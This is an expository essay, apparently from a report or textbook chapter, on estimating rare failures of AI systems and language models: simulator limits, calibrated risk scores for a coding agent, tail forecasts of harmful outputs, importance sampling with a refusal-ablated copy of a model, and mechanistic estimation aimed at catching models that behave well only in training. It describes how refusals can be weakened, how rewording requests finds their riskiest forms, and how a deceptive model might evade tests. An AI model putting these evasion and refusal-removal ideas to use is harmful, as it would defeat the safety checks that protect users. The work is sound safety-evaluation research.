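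More simulated tests cannot correct for conditions that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a driverless car completes 3 million simulated drives without a crash, which bounds its crash rate in the simulator at about 1 in a million with 95% confidence. If the simulator has no black ice, and the real car meets black ice on one drive in 10,000 and crashes half the time, its real crash rate is at least 1 in 20,000. That is 50 times the bound, and the real crash rate would be the same after 3 billion simulated drives.

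A sample is also likely to miss some rare hazards when there are many of them. If an environment has 100 rare rules and each appears in 1 per cent of rollouts, 300 rollouts will miss about five of the rules on average. Cleaning the data can make this worse. Wang and colleagues warn that a filter for unusual records may remove emergency stops and half-hidden pedestrians. They describe ReSim, a driving simulator whose developers added hazardous driving to its training data.

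The problem is worse when a system is trained and tested in the same world model. The cart planner whose model lacks a wall would get an excellent result if tested in that model, because every simulated run would end at the large reward. Its policy would have been chosen for exploiting the same error that the test contains. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the value of such a test depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test and on how well the simulation covers real conditions.

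A developer can still get a valid bound by measuring how often the simulator is wrong. On any drive where it makes no error that affects the car, the car behaves as it would in reality. Therefore

real crash rate ≤ simulated crash rate + share of real drives on which the simulator is wrong in a way that matters.

If no such error appears in 3,000 real drives, that share is at most 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding the 1 in a million from the simulated drives hardly changes the total. But 3,000 real drives without a crash would have given the same bound without a simulator.

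The simulator helps when developers can check it on data the new car did not have to collect. Replaying 3 million recorded human drives without finding an error would bound the share at 1 in a million for conditions like those in the recordings. The new car might still get into situations that human drivers avoid, so its developers would have to show that it gets into them no more often than human drivers do, or test the simulator separately in those situations.

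## Risk predictors and forecasts of rare failures

A company that runs an AI coding agent might want two kinds of forecast. One gives the probability that a particular action will do harm, so the company can block dangerous actions. The other gives the number of harmful actions to expect in the next million actions. Developers can check the first kind case by case, using calibration error and ranking accuracy. The second kind is harder to check because the harm may not have happened yet.

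### Predicting harm case by case

Suppose a risk predictor scores a million of the agent's actions, with these results:

| Action | Number | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Cost of a failure | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 900,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | $100 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Editing a file | 99,900 | 10% | 10% | $100 | $999,000 | $999,000 |
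| Deleting a database | 100 | 1% | 20% | $1 million | $1 million | $20 million |

The calibration error is

(100/1,000,000) × |0.20 − 0.01| = 0.000019,

which is almost perfect. Ranking accuracy is also high. If we pair every failed action with every successful one and count ties as half, the failed action has the higher predicted risk 95.00 per cent of the time. Correcting the prediction for deletions would raise this only to 95.01 per cent. Yet the predictor puts the total loss at about $2 million, when it is really $21 million.

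A calibration plot could hide the problem too, because a bin for all predictions below 10 per cent would mix the 100 deletions with 900,000 file reads. The company would find the error by grouping cases by type of action, which it knows beforehand, as with the icy roads in the driving example. A random sample of 10,000 actions would contain only about one deletion, so the company has to sample deletions separately. It could also multiply each action's score by the amount at stake. The score stays proper if the company fixes that amount before it knows the outcome. Weighting by the damage that occurred would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

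Either remedy requires a meaningful scale of severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 safety benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity include a principled justification for those levels. A developer cannot tell from a scale of 1 to 5 whether the worst level is five times as bad as the mildest or, as in the table, 10,000 times. Yu and colleagues suggest converting failure rates into expected financial losses, which in their example come to about $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform.

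Separate sampling works here because a fifth of the deletions fail. If one in 100,000 failed, even a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no failures, and the company would have to forecast the failure rate without having seen one.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such forecasts for language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if someone asks again, because it chooses its words partly at random. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that the query produces the bad behaviour. Even if every test query gets a safe answer, some will have a higher p than others.

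The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each test query.
2. Convert each value to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 1 in a million becomes −2.6, one half becomes 0.37, and 99 per cent becomes 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a forecast can never imply a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
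4. Extend the line to the level that one query in n exceeds, by setting S(ψ) = 1/n.

Since a is negative, we can write c = −1/a. The forecast for the riskiest of n queries is then

−ln p(n) = K · n^(−c), where K = e^(−cb).

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of 1 in a billion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in a million. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query will have a probability of 1 in 10,000 among 10,000 queries, about 1 in 460 among 100,000, and about 1 in 60 among a million.

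#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, they measured how likely each query was to produce a fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

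The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten, so it extrapolates from average behaviour. The table gives the mean error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
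| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line fitted to the tail underestimated the riskiest query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline, which was fitted to the whole distribution. This is good evidence that fitting the tail works better, although the two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten multiple-choice questions into one measure.

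An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, is still large for a safety case. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

The low share of underestimates is also a sign of bias. The method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds. Even a perfect forecast would be too low about 63 per cent of the time, because the probability that at least one of n queries exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The actual forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time, which suggests that the line tends to overestimate, the safer direction for a developer deciding on a release.

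Counting only one fixed sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly and counted those that contained a key word. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability of producing such an answer were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the riskiest query in the test would remain the riskiest in use. The method predicted 75 per cent of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below one half in the test to above one half in the larger set.

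They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that won more often.

#### How far the line can go

The longest forecasts in these experiments covered about three orders of magnitude. A forecast from a test of 1,000 queries to a service that answers a billion would have to cover six.

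In extreme value theory, using the straight line means assuming that the scores' shape parameter ξ is zero. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with the scaling laws for pretraining loss, which is suggestive but not a proof. We can test how much the forecast depends on this assumption by fitting curves with other values of ξ to the same two points, the riskiest query in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000.

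| Shape parameter ξ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a million |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.18% |
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 14% |

An estimate of ξ from ten values would have a standard error of about 0.3, so the data could not tell these cases apart.

The line also cannot predict a separate kind of failure, just as the hospital's record of ordinary power cuts could not reveal the rare long ones. If one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that switches off the model's refusals, a test of 1,000 queries has a 2 per cent chance of including such a query.

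### Measuring tiny probabilities with an unsafe model

Finding rare harmful answers by sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that testing one answer per request often misses harmful behaviour. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

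To avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request, they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of each model by weakening the direction in its internal activations that is associated with refusing. They then sampled answers from the copy, had an automated judge mark the harmful ones, and weighted each by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe copy.

Suppose the original answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy once in five. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is

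100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

Drawing 500 answers from the original would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding even one harmful answer.

The copy has to give the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the copy almost never gives, 500 samples will probably miss that half. The estimator is unbiased, but only because a rare sample would include such an answer with an enormous weight. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing the copy with the original and by switching to the original partway through an answer. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

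The method matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The estimates from plain samples are themselves rough, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at rates much below 1 in 10,000. The method also produces estimates as low as 1 in 200 billion, which would take too many samples to check.

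#### The worst of n unseen queries

Angell and colleagues then had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Small changes in wording made a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28 per cent with the worst paraphrase.

They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, using 30 per cent to predict the risk on the other 70 per cent. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

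1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Collecting 500 answers to every paraphrase takes about 3.9 million answers per model, compared with 77 million at 10,000 each. Angell and colleagues describe the predictions as reliable and show them in a graph, but give no error figure.

The test was easier than a real deployment because nearly every "unseen" query was a new wording of a request that the forecasters had already measured. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so the chance that a random split left none of them in the first group was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500.

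They also took F directly from the observed risks, without fitting a curve to the tail, so the forecast can't include risks higher than that of the worst query in the first group. Suppose one query in 5,000 exceeds some danger level. The first group has about 2,318 queries, and there is a 63 per cent chance that none of them exceeds it. In that case, the forecast chance that at least one of the other 5,407 queries exceeds it is zero, while the true chance is 66 per cent. If the first group happens to contain one such query, the forecast jumps to 90 per cent. Combining these risk estimates with a fitted tail, as Angell and colleagues suggest, would remove the limit but would again require an assumption about the tail's shape.

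### Estimating risk from a network's internals

Both methods need queries on which the model at least comes close to failing, and a developer may be unable to find any. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center proposed estimating the probability of catastrophe from the network's structure instead.

In the simplest version of this method, the analyst describes the distribution of inputs by its mean and covariance and calculates approximately how each layer of the network changes them. The analyst then continues the calculation through the catastrophe detector to estimate the probability that it flags the output, without running the network on any actual input.

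The difficulty is knowing which parts of the calculation are related. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of 1 in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a flag is 1 in 10¹⁸, and about 3 million samples are enough to estimate it. But if one cause triggers all three together, the true probability is 1 in a million, a trillion times higher.

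The Center's own proposal contains a similar failure. One layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next calculates it again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that treats each layer separately models the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50 per cent chance of agreement.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that estimating a model's probability of catastrophe exactly is computationally infeasible in general, but hopes for estimates good enough to distinguish a benign model from one that deliberately behaves well in training. Even a deceptive model that almost always recognises a test should occasionally fail to, which would give it a higher probability of catastrophe than a benign model. This argument would fail if the model made no such mistakes on any input the analyst considered, or if the detector could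 never recognise the harm.

#### From small transformers to random networks

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first experiments on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice on a random input. They found the true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and they limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

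The best method based on the model's internals split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token. Wu and Hilton point out that with a cryptographic hash function, searching for an input that produces a given output is infeasible, although the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

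The Alignment Research Center later concentrated on simpler networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of a randomly initialised network from its weights alone. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using the computation needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. In such cases, the computation needed for a million samples could be used to estimate the probability of a 1-in-100-million event, which the samples themselves would usually miss.

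This is progress on the tail, but random networks have not learned anything. The method starts from a simple approximation that training can invalidate, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to need extra information about which departures from that approximation matter, updated throughout training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still describes the aim as inferring the rate of catastrophe without any catastrophic samples, which nobody has yet done for a trained frontier model.

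### Changed queries and mistaken judges

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If all the riskiest queries are 100 times as common in deployment as in the test, 100,000 deployment queries carry as much risk from them as 10 million test queries. In the earlier example, the forecast for the riskiest query would rise from about 1 in 460 to 1 in 15. The factor is usually unknown because attackers adapt to the model. The paraphrase experiment suggests it could be large, since people who reword a request until it works will end up with its riskiest versions.

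A judge's mistakes matter more as the true rate falls. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. A judge that misses a whole category of harm makes the estimate too low, and extra samples will not correct it.

Importance sampling can magnify false alarms. In the example with 500 answers from an unsafe copy, the harmful answers have an average weight of 0.0005. The harmless ones have an average weight of about 1.25, because the original gives them more often than the copy does. Wrongly flagging one harmless answer would therefore add about 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. People should read the flagged answers, starting with those with the largest weights. This takes little work, since there are only about 100 of them. Finding harmful answers that the judge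 missed takes much more.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

If a forecast event has not happened, ordinary scores favour whichever forecaster gave it the lowest probability. One way round this is to test the method on events that are rare but still measurable. Wu and Hilton did so with a score that compares an estimate p with the true probability q:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

A tenfold underestimate receives a penalty of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4, however rare the event is. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, which is awkward because methods that search for failing inputs often find none and so estimate zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* adds a small constant that keeps the penalty finite. If the constant is a thousandth of the true probability, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 993, roughly that of a thousandfold underestimate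 without the constant.

The choice of penalty can change which method scores best. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, a newer method had smaller errors than pairing activations when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, pairing activations did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a release is safe might reasonably prefer that method. But all these comparisons require the true probability, so they test a method on other events, not on the one the developer needs to forecast.

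#### Intermediate levels

A developer can learn more about the event itself by dividing the path to it into levels. If L₁, L₂ and so on are increasing levels of danger, the probability of reaching the last one is

P(L₁) · P(L₂ given L₁) · P(L₃ given L₂) · …

Suppose a forecaster estimates that a catastrophic deletion happens in 1 in a million tasks, by breaking it into six steps that each have a one in ten chance of happening once the previous one has happened. In the early steps, the agent might gain access to a live database and then draft a command to delete it. In 10,000 tasks, about 1,000 should reach the first step, 100 the second and 10 the third. The developer can score the forecasts for those steps with an ordinary proper scoring rule even if no deletion has occurred.

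Suppose one step really has a probability of three in ten, which makes the catastrophe three times as likely as forecast. Under the log score, the regret for that step is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.15 nats

for each case that reaches it. If the developer scored only the final event, the same error would cost about 0.0000013 nats per task. Scoring the step makes the error over 100,000 times more visible, provided that enough cases reach the step.

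To get those cases, the developer can save the agent's state whenever it reaches a level and restart many runs from there. With 1,000 independent runs at each of six levels, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. The newer method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* similarly moves a language model's activations in steps towards those that produce the rare token. It sometimes severely underestimated the token's probability because its assumed distribution of activations had the wrong tail.

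The levels also have to be stages that runs pass through before they fail. If half of all catastrophic deletions come from a harmless-looking clean-up script, with none of the earlier warning signs, a test that restarts only from suspicious states will usually miss that half.

Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring a system after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which can also be used to check the forecast. In the earlier example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 460. Suppose the developer finds one with a probability of 1 in 10. If the forecast were right, only about one query in 26 million would be that risky, so the chance of finding one among 100,000 would be about 0.4 per cent. That would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low, and the developer might have it before the model gave any harmful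 answers.
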